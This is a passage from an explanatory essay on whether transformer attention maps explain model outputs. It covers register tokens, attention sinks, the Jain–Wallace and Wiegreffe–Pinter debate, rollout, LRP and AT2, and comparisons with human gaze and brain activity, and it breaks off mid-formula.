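An attention map of a lighthouse photograph may be brightest in a plain stretch of sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced such spots to tokens with an unusually large norm, or overall magnitude. These tokens mostly came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They had lost much of the information about their own patch and instead carried information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks reuse redundant patches as working space. When they trained networks with a few added blank tokens, called registers, the registers took over this role and the bright background spots disappeared.

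In a photo of a lighthouse, a patch of uniform sky should have low saliency in V1 because its neighbours are similar. The same redundancy makes the patch a convenient place for a transformer to store other information. A bright spot there in the attention map can accurately show where the class token gets its information and still mislead readers into thinking that the network used the sky to recognise the lighthouse.

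In language models, some tokens, often the first in the text, receive a large share of attention in layer after layer. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. One common explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head's attention must go somewhere even when no token has useful information for it. Attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the head's output.

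Jiang and colleagues (2025) revised parts of the original account of registers in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They found that fewer than ten neurons produced the large norms. In the model they traced, the large norms appeared after the sixth layer's MLP, and the concentrated attention followed. By changing these neurons' activity, they could move the outliers to other patches, or to a blank token added to the trained network, without retraining. This is strong evidence that the outliers do not depend on anything important at those places in the image.

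*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests on more models. It confirmed that the outliers in DINOv2-G, the very large model at the centre of the 2023 work, tend to appear in redundant areas. It also found outliers in small models, as did *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, although Darcet and colleagues had not expected them there. In DINOv2-L, a smaller model from the same family, a dominant spot in the attention map did not correspond to a large norm. A token can therefore receive a lot of attention without being one of the outliers that registers were meant to absorb.

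Engineers still run into the problem. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (November 2026) describes a robot controller whose attention gathered on a few fixed cells of its camera images. The cause was the numbers that encode each cell's position. One cell's had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. The engineers added registers to the existing network, but early in training these had not taken over the role of the outlier cells. They also gave every attention layer a learned sink, which is an extra entry in the softmax that belongs to no part of the image:

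$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

In the four-bar example, a sink with a score $b$ of 4 would take 0.70 of the weight and leave 0.095 for each upright bar. After these changes and further training, the attention followed a bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for.

The engineers describe the outlier cells as "parking spots" without content, whereas the outliers in the 2023 work carried information about the whole image. Both descriptions may be right, since the outliers had different causes. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) argues that sinks often reflect organised computation, and some engineers now use them. *OccamToken* (2026) uses a register's score as the threshold for discarding image tokens, which reduces the computation needed to run a vision-language model.

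### Shares, sums and readouts

Softmax creates competition, since raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. But those weights only affect how much each token contributes to one query's output. A weight of 0.043 from an upright bar's query does not weaken the tilted bar's token, and another query or another head may give that token a weight close to 1. Suppression in V1 lowers the response itself, so every brain area that receives it gets a weaker signal.

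Softmax can give nearly all the weight to one token if its score is far above the rest, and that token is the one that best matches the query. Under the V1 hypothesis, the winner is the location with the highest response, regardless of any query. A weighted sum also mixes information from many places, while the maximum rule uses only the highest response.

V1 is supposed to have one saliency map, whereas ViT-B/16 produces 28,368 attention maps for a standard image. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head produces a separate map for the query from each of the 197 tokens. Researchers often show only the class token's map from the last layer, averaged over heads, but the choice of layer matters. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026) describes an encoder whose class-token attention is spread over edges and textures in the first layers, covers a whole cat in the middle layers, and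 is concentrated on the cat's head in the last ones. The choice of head matters too. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) reported whichever of the 32 heads in each transformer captioning model best matched human gaze. The V1 hypothesis would be much harder to refute if its supporters could choose among thousands of maps in this way.

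The readout also differs. Under the V1 hypothesis, the superior colliculus applies one fixed rule to all V1 responses. In a transformer, the effect of an attention weight depends on the values, the matrix that combines the heads and every later layer, all of which the network learns. Two heads could therefore have identical attention maps and opposite effects on the answer. Attention rollout combines the maps of all layers and, as Nishankar and colleagues explain, averages each one with an identity matrix to account for the residual path, but it still leaves out the values.

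## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began in 2019 with recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads text one word at a time.

In the main model that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word $t$. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model adds up the weighted hidden states. For a yes-or-no question, the output is

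$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A word's contribution to the total is its attention weight multiplied by $\theta\cdot h_t$, and the attention map shows only the weight. If $\theta\cdot h_t$ is zero, the word contributes nothing however much attention it gets. The hidden state of one word also carries information about others, because the network has read the whole text before the attention layer does anything.

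### Agreement and uniqueness

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that very different weights should lead to a different output.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), tau averaged about 0.39 with the gradient and 0.34 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. When a simpler network processed each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to 0.69 on the film sentences and about 0.65 on the sports posts. This suggests that much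 of the disagreement came from the recurrent network, which spreads information from one word across its neighbours.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, attention highlighted "waste" and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this by 0.006. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts. The clearest exception was the hospital notes of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. In these notes, a few words determined the model's answer, and moving attention away from them changed it.

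The formula makes these alternatives less surprising. Reviews in IMDb, another set of film reviews, average 179 words. Many different sets of 179 weights can leave the output unchanged, because the weights only have to add up to one and produce the same total.

In the question about Sandra, who travelled to the garden, the search moved attention from "garden" in her sentence to "garden" in John's, and the answer hardly changed. Because the word is the same, either sentence could supply the right answer. The swap shows only that the model could have answered without attending to Sandra's sentence.

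### Weights that a trained model could produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it false.

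Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They gave every word the same attention weight, retrained the models, and compared F1 scores, which combine a classifier's missed cases and false alarms into one number. The score barely fell on a set of news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They dropped the two news datasets, since attention can hardly explain the output of a model that does almost as well without it.

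They also trained the original model eight times from different random starting points. On notes from patients without diabetes, attention already varied widely between these runs, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights for those notes.

To find alternatives that a model could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a second network that imitates the predictions of the first while attending differently. For each text, training minimises

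$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in attention is worth. On IMDb, one adversary's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) that ends at 0.69. So a trained model can reach the same answers with quite different attention, but the differences were smaller than those from the separate searches.

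Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it could classify with them. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
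| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights worked much worse on every dataset except the anaemia notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter.

That is convincing as a claim about words, but it does not establish that the attention map is faithful. The adversary might have encoded its prediction in the hidden state at "was" and then attended to "was". Its attention map would then be correct about the adversary but useless to a network that processes each word without context. The adversary is also a different network, so its attention cannot show that the original network's map is wrong. Jain and Wallace kept the original network but gave it attention weights that it would not have produced. Neither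 experiment measures how much each word contributed to the output under the original attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence about agreement, but others have since questioned it. Chaszczewicz cites Neely and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that testing a method by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly right. Attribution methods often disagree among themselves, and Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no such method can meet a particular small set of reasonable requirements at once. Still, in Jain and Wallace's results, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other noticeably better on average than either agreed with attention. Attention was therefore the outlier in their models, although the other two methods could also be wrong.

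In a follow-up, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) used hospital records to predict outcomes such as readmission within 30 days. They measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding attention to a recurrent network raised the readmission score from 0.63 to 0.71, so this test avoids the complaint about datasets that do not need attention. They then replaced the learned weights with ones from a much simpler model, which scores each word by how strongly it is associated with the outcome. The readmission score fell only to 0.69, and the score for complications of knee surgery rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The replacement weights could differ considerably from the learned ones, but they also favoured informative words. The result therefore shows that the model could use more than one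 sensible set of weights, not that the weights were irrelevant.

### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard, testing only whether the weights rank the hidden states, not the original words, by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's classification changed. They used five- and ten-class tasks, in which a changed answer is more informative than in a yes-or-no task.

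Erasing the item with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random item. But in 84 to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the classification. Redundancy probably explains part of this, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith ranked the inputs to a model's attention layer and erased them in order, from the top down, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, here the rate at which the model's confidence in its decision changes with each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention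 ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

These results support limited trust in attention when each weight applies to a single word, and less when it applies to a mixture of words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, even in the models that had two. Transformers mix information between words in every layer, so the 2019 experiments do not show whether attention weights explain a transformer's output, though they give little reason for optimism.

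### Following attention through many layers

In the tenth layer of a transformer, a large weight on the seventh word is really a weight on whatever information has gathered at that position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this information back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result with an identity matrix to represent the residual path, and multiplies the layers together:

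$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar A^{(l)}$ holds the averaged weights of layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The strength of a route through the layers is the product of the weights along it. $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the strengths of all routes from input token $j$ to token $i$ in the final layer.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. The ranking of words by this effect had a correlation of only 0.29 with their ranking by last-layer attention, but 0.71 with their ranking by rollout. Rollout did much worse on a larger pretrained model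 that classified film reviews, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.54 on the verb task.

Attention rollout's main flaw is that it leaves out the values. In the earlier example of three upright bars and a tilted one, the tilted bar supplied the whole attention output of 1.3, but rollout over a single layer gives it only about 0.02, half its attention weight of 0.043. Rollout also omits the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on the method, uses "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for actual changes in the hidden states.

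*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also produces the same map whichever class scores highest. On Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans, with patches removed by attention masking, rollout had a deletion score of 0.413, compared with 0.407 for the last layer's attention alone and 0.512 for a random order (lower is better). Both maps therefore contain some information about what the classifier used, but combining the layers did not add any.

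One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. If the output of one attention layer is $o = \sum_j w_j v_j$, with weights $w_j$ and values $v_j$, then

$$w_j\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial w_j} = w_j v_j$$

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient takes into account the value that the weight alone leaves out. In the example, this gives each upright bar 0 and the tilted bar 1.3, exactly what each contributed. Serrano and Smith had already tried this product in 2019, and erasing weights in the order it ranked them often changed the model's answer with slightly fewer erasures than ranking by the gradient alone.

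In a deep network, the gradient also reflects how later layers respond to small changes, and it depends on the chosen class. Gradient attention rollout, which uses these gradients, scored 0.336 on the breast scans. As with Grad-CAM, averaging its maps over the three classes removed most of its advantage over plain rollout, worsening the score to 0.409.

### Passing relevance through attention

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), earlier implementations of LRP for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass relevance through the MLPs.

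You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, explain how AttnLRP treats attention. Each term in the attention output is a weight multiplied by a value, and the method gives half of the term's relevance to each. It then passes the weights' share back to the scores from which softmax computed them:

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(w_j) - w_j \sum_m R(w_m)\Big)$$

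Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $R$ is relevance. In the four-bar example, the tilted bar's value and its weight each receive a relevance of 0.65. Each upright bar has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.319, so its score receives $2 \times (0 - 0.319 \times 0.65)$, or about −0.41. The negative sign makes sense because the upright bars take attention away from the only bar that contributes to the output. Removing one of them would raise the output from 1.3 to 1.9.

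An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the values. It therefore shows what attention moved but doesn't explain the weights themselves. In the example, it assigns the upright bars zero relevance, which misses their effect on the tilted bar's weight.

But on real text, the simpler variant did better. You et al. applied four methods to BERT, a standard 12-layer transformer, and compared each method's scores with the effect of removing single words. They also removed words in ranked order, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked. In the table, a larger gap between these two tests means the ranking better separated important words from unimportant ones.

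| Method | Correlation with removal, SST | Correlation with removal, IMDb | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Removing single words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its softmax rule, which relies on small changes in the scores to predict the effect of removing a word entirely. Skipping the rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

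The last row gives a reason not to treat single-word removal as the truth. On the long IMDb reviews, its ranking had less than half the gap of either LRP method. A long review often repeats its point, so removing any one word may barely change the model's output even if the words matter together.

AttnLRP also depends on how a network arranges its calculations. Take the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the halving rule gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. You et al. confirmed the problem with two small attention networks that compute the same function in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. It may be good for a map to reflect some of a network's internal workings, but the order of a multiplication should hardly affect it.

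### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging the heads treats them all as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to rely on each one. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of text $i$ the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to that text while the model writes the answer in question. There is one learned coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head.

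To learn the coefficients, they ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, giving each token a one-half chance of being removed in each run. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted how these removals changed the probability of the model's answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a single run.

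In one example, the language model Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and outputs the length of a player's shortest field goal. One attention head in layer 19 attends strongly to the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attend to apparently unrelated text. Averaging the attention weights across all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

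Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models, including one that reasons at length before it answers. AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removal better than averaged attention or gradients did, and about as well as a separate model fitted to many removals from the text being examined. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself, so AT2 had not merely fitted the quirks of one dataset.

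The success of AT2 shows that attention weights contain reliable information about what the model uses, but not that the heads with large coefficients carry that information to the answer. A head that always attends to the important sentence would get a large coefficient even if disabling that head changed nothing. AT2 also adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent cases where two sentences state the same fact and either one would be enough.

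*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. Its method predicts how blocking attention to an image region would affect each part of the model's reasoning. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 attention values for each region. The method learns only from cases in which the model's final answer was correct. That may be a weakness, since people often want an explanation most when a model has made a mistake.

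### Why a head attends where it does

AT2 takes the weights as given. Explaining the weights themselves requires going back to the score between two tokens, $x_i^T W_q^T W_k x_j$. Interpretability researchers approximate a token's list of numbers as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as "a woman's name". If token $i$ contains features $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and token $j$ contains features $d_b$ with strengths $g_b$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

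$$x_i^T W_q^T W_k\, x_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\,\big(d_a^T W_q^T W_k\, d_b\big)$$

Researchers at Anthropic began to trace attention through such feature interactions in 2025.

Suppose an attention head at the word "she" gives "Sandra" a score of 5 and "John" a score of 2. A pair of features for "refers to a person" and "is a person" adds 2 to both scores. Another pair, for "refers to a woman" and "is a woman's name", adds 3 to Sandra's score only. Only the second pair makes the scores differ, so it alone explains why Sandra gets 95% of the attention and John 5%. Deleting the feature "is a woman's name" from Sandra's token should bring the split to 50:50, which a researcher can check by running the model again.

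An account of this kind explains why the head attended to Sandra, which a heat map of weights cannot do. The features are an approximation, though, and usually leave some of each score unexplained. A full explanation also needs to cover what information the head moves, which depends on the values. For some heads, this information is fairly simple to describe. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Wu and others on "retrieval heads", which copy information directly from a text given to the model.

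### Attention weights by the standards used for V1

According to the V1 hypothesis, the superior colliculus reads the saliency map, but neuroscientists have had to infer what it does with V1's signals. In an AI network, the code specifies exactly how later steps use the attention map. However, those steps depend on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, whereas the colliculus is supposed to need only V1's map.

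Interventions on V1 also have a clear expected result, because activating one spot should move the eyes to the corresponding place. Raising an attention weight has no fixed effect of that kind, and might improve an answer, worsen it or leave it unchanged. In the four-bar example, an upright bar's weight is about seven times the tilted bar's, yet setting the upright bar's weight to zero without rescaling the others leaves the output unchanged.

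Researchers can, however, run experiments on neural networks that they cannot yet run on V1. Nobody has weakened the inhibition between V1 neurons while leaving their basic responses intact. Jain and Wallace did something comparable in a network when they changed the attention weights and kept the hidden states. In a transformer, researchers can do this for any head, or keep the weights and change the values. They can also hold attention in later layers fixed or let it change, which separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads' attention.

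Some of the best evidence for the V1 hypothesis came from its prediction that an item shown to a different eye from its neighbours attracts gaze, even though people cannot see the difference. Rival maps would not have predicted this. Attention weights lack a comparable success. AT2 outperformed gradients, but the model fitted directly to removals, which doesn't use attention, did about as well as AT2. *AtMan* (2023), which measures importance by altering attention and observing the result, was better than rollout at finding the relevant text in a set of reading questions, with an average precision of 73.7 against 23.1. That favours intervening on attention over reading off its weights. Feature interactions may offer something closer to the V1 test, because they can be used to predict which feature to delete in order to redirect a head, which a heat map over words cannot do.

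The V1 hypothesis also predicted a whole distribution of reaction times without fitting any parameters. AT2 fits a coefficient for every attention head. CP-LRP fits none, but the correlation between its scores and the effect of removing words was 0.52 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the scores rise in proportion to the effects, not that they match the effects in size.

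This last comparison sets a little stricter a test for networks than for people. People's reaction times vary from trial to trial, so a prediction passes if its error is small relative to that variation. A network under fixed settings gives practically the same output every time, so almost any error in a prediction will show. Within a single layer, the product of weight and value already gives each token's contribution exactly, but it is hard to predict what the remaining layers will do with that contribution.

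## Comparing model attention with human gaze and brain activity

An eye tracker records where people look without any reference to a network, so gaze is a tempting standard for judging a network's maps. Stefani and colleagues write the usual score as

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{S}\big(\Phi(f, x, \hat y),\, G\big)\big]$$

Here $\Phi(f, x, \hat y)$ is the attribution map for the model's predicted class, $G$ is the map of human gaze, $\mathcal{S}$ measures how similar the two maps are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures. A low score may mean that the model uses parts of the picture that people ignore, or that the method describes the model badly. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it depends on both the model $f$ and the method $\Phi$.

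The result also depends on the similarity measure $\mathcal{S}$. On chest X-rays, one of Stefani and colleagues' networks scored close to perfect similarity with human gaze on two measures, but the correlation between its maps and the gaze maps was close to zero. They explain that two maps can cover the same region but differ in which parts they mark as most important.

### Four captioning models

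Christian and colleagues trained four models to caption photographs. Each model has an encoder, which turns the photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of cells, and a decoder, which writes the caption and gives every cell an attention weight for each word. The encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the decoder is either an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) or a transformer. All four combinations learned from the same captions with the same settings.

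The researchers then tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at 200 photographs with people in them. In the "describe" task, 22 students described the scene. In the "social" task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models did both tasks too.

The table gives each model's average correlation with a viewer's gaze, as a percentage of the average correlation between two viewers. This human ceiling is low (0.25 for describing and 0.27 for the social task), and a model could exceed it, because one person's gaze is a noisy predictor of another's. The last column gives the correlation between the maps for the two tasks.

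| Encoder and decoder | Describe | Social | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 0.745 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 83% | 81% | 0.767 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 60% | 74% | 0.344 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 47% | 57% | 0.349 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.658 |

The LSTM decoders matched human gaze better than the transformers did, even though each LSTM has only one attention map per word and the researchers could pick the best-matching of each transformer's 32 heads. They chose each transformer's head using some photographs and tested it on others. Every split of the photographs led to the same head, so the match was not due to chance. However, the transformer scores describe only the head that best matched gaze, and the other 31 also contribute to the caption.

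People look at different things when their task changes. The LSTM models' maps changed less between tasks than people's gaze did, and the transformers' maps changed more. The comparison is rough because the models had extra training before the social task, while the people were only given different instructions.

The LSTM maps were also almost flat. They spread attention over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 cells, compared with about 18 to 26 for human gaze and 91 to 148 for the transformers. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the cells, so a map can score well even if its highest weight barely exceeds its lowest. When a decoder's weights are nearly equal, it receives roughly the plain average of the whole picture, and the order of the weights can hardly affect the caption. Averaging over the words of a caption may have hidden some sharper focus, but the maps that best matched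 gaze may still have been the ones that affected the captions least. Christian and colleagues did not test this by removing cells or changing weights.

Their simplest baselines give a stronger reason for doubt. For each photograph, they made a map of where people had looked on the other 199, which mostly marks the centre. In the describe task, this map reached 94% of the ceiling, more than any of the four models. In the social task, outlines of the people in the photograph reached 98%. Neither map uses a captioning model, so a high score cannot show that a map is faithful to one. When the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to look at the centre, the convolutional-LSTM model's score fell from 89% to 54% in the describe task and 68% in the social task. Its attention therefore contained some information about where people look in a particular photograph.

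### What the maps predict in the brain

Christian and colleagues also compared the maps with fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed about 1,000 photographs. For every point on the cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of a map's 196 values to the responses, then tested how well that sum predicted responses to other photographs.

Programs that compute bottom-up saliency, including the one by Itti and colleagues, predicted activity in early visual cortex well and in higher areas less well. The best program marks places that depart from the typical statistics of photographs. In early visual cortex, which includes V1, it accounted for 17.7% of the variation that a map could predict. The captioning models' attention predicted activity in the higher areas better than a simple edge map did.

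This agrees with the V1 hypothesis that saliency is computed early, but in early visual cortex the edge map, at 14.6%, did nearly as well as the best saliency program. Neurons there respond to edges whether or not the edges are salient. The result therefore does not settle whether the V1 signal in photographs reflects saliency or just contrast, a question Veale and colleagues raised.

Attention maps predicted activity in the parietal cortex worst, although the researchers had expected them to predict it best. The researchers suggest that the task may be responsible, because participants kept their eyes on the centre and only had to indicate whether they had seen each photograph before.

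The brain data also ranked the models differently from the gaze data. The decoder mattered most for matching gaze, but the encoder mattered most for predicting brain activity. With the convolutional encoder, the transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the LSTM, while the LSTM matched gaze better. How human-like a model's attention appears therefore depends on whether it is compared with gaze or brain activity, and neither ranking measures what produced the captions.

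### Gaze-like heads without labels

Training can make a network's attention resemble human gaze even without gaze data. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 vision transformers on the same photographs, half with labels and half with a method called DINO. In DINO, a "student" network receives large and small pieces of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives only large ones.

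The researchers ran these networks separately on each frame of a video that 104 people had watched, and treated the peak of each head's attention map as its gaze position. They then compared the five best heads of each network with the typical human gaze path. Only the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to that path as typically developing adults were (p = 0.10 for the difference). Networks of the same design trained with labels were much further from it.

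In the layers that matched gaze best, the DINO heads fell into three groups. About a sixth concentrated on faces, most covered whole figures, and the rest covered the background. The face heads resembled human gaze most, but their attention was on faces about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. In a clip of two boys talking, viewers looked back and forth between the boys, while the face heads mostly stayed on one of them. The networks processed each frame separately, so they had no information about movement. The match with gaze was weaker for cartoons, and weaker still for nature films.

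The face heads also highlighted singletons in simple displays, such as an item that differed from the rest in colour or orientation. This need not conflict with Mehrani and Tsotsos's results. They averaged over all channels, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues looked at the class token's attention in selected groups of heads and used only five displays.

Because the networks differed in training, not design, this is good evidence that training affects how gaze-like attention becomes. It does not show that the gaze-like heads explain the output, because the researchers did not switch off any heads (a 12-layer network of this kind has 72) to see what changed. *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of similar comparisons for language models, also warns that a resemblance between attention and gaze does not mean the mechanisms are the same.

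### Making the map more like gaze

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, measured plausibility by similarity to human gaze and faithfulness by deletion and insertion tests. They first treated the gaze maps themselves as explanations of the networks. For two image classifiers, the gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, as one would expect if the classifiers used features that people did not look at.

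For two networks that detect vehicles and people in driving scenes, however, maps of where people looked while searching for vehicles did better than the gradient-based maps on most of the insertion tests, although the viewers knew nothing about the networks. Part of the reason may be that the gradient-based maps of these detectors were noisy or fragmented. A detector also has to use the vehicles to find them, so a map that covers the vehicles has an advantage.

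The researchers then built a method with eight parameters that control how it combines and smooths a network's gradients and activations, and tuned them to make the maps look like gaze. For the classifiers, the tuned maps were more plausible but in most cases slightly less faithful. For the detectors, they improved on nearly every measure of plausibility and faithfulness. Making a map more like gaze can therefore help or harm its faithfulness, depending on the network's task.

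Similarity to human gaze also poorly predicted which of the detectors' individual maps were faithful. Its correlation with the insertion score was 0.18 for one detector, which explains only about 3% of the variation in scores, and 0.09 for the other. It had no significant correlation with the deletion score. *There is More to Attention* (2025) sensibly scores vision transformer maps separately on faithfulness and on similarity to human gaze.

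### Training the model towards human attention

Liu, Zhang and colleagues changed the maps but not the networks. Another approach is to change the network so that it relies on what people rely on. A faithful map of that network should also be easy to read. Fel (2024) proposes this in *Sparks of Explainability* as one response to finding that attribution maps did little to help people understand networks in complex cases.

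The best-known attempt is an earlier paper, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022). It compared gradient maps of 84 networks with maps from online games in which players marked the parts of a photograph that they thought important for recognising the object. The players' maps therefore record judgement rather than gaze. The best match reached only 38% of the agreement between groups of players, and beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less. The most accurate network classified 85.8% of images correctly but scored 22% on the same measure, no better than a network that classified 63% correctly.

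They then trained four networks with an extra term in the objective. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\| z(\mathcal{P}_i(g))^{+} - z(\mathcal{P}_i(h))^{+} \big\|_2$$

The first term penalises wrong classifications. In the second term, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $h$ is the human map. $\mathcal{P}_i$ makes progressively coarser copies of each map, $z$ puts them on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average values. This "neural harmonizer" raised a vision transformer's match with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

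A better match was expected because the network was trained to produce it. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the network itself had changed. Fel and colleagues asked people and networks to decide whether photographs contained an animal, showing them between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels against a background of noise. The harmonised transformer's accuracy depended on the visible pixels much as people's did, although it had not been trained for this. The ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently.

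This is close to a test of faithfulness, because the researchers changed the input and measured the answers. But they chose the pixels using the human maps, not the network's own. The experiment shows that the harmonised network could work from the features that people find important, but it might still use other features when they are present, such as the snow behind a husky.

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained the attention layers of ViT-B/16 on maps of human attention for 10,000 photographs. The objective was

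$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(t, t_0) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(R, G)$$

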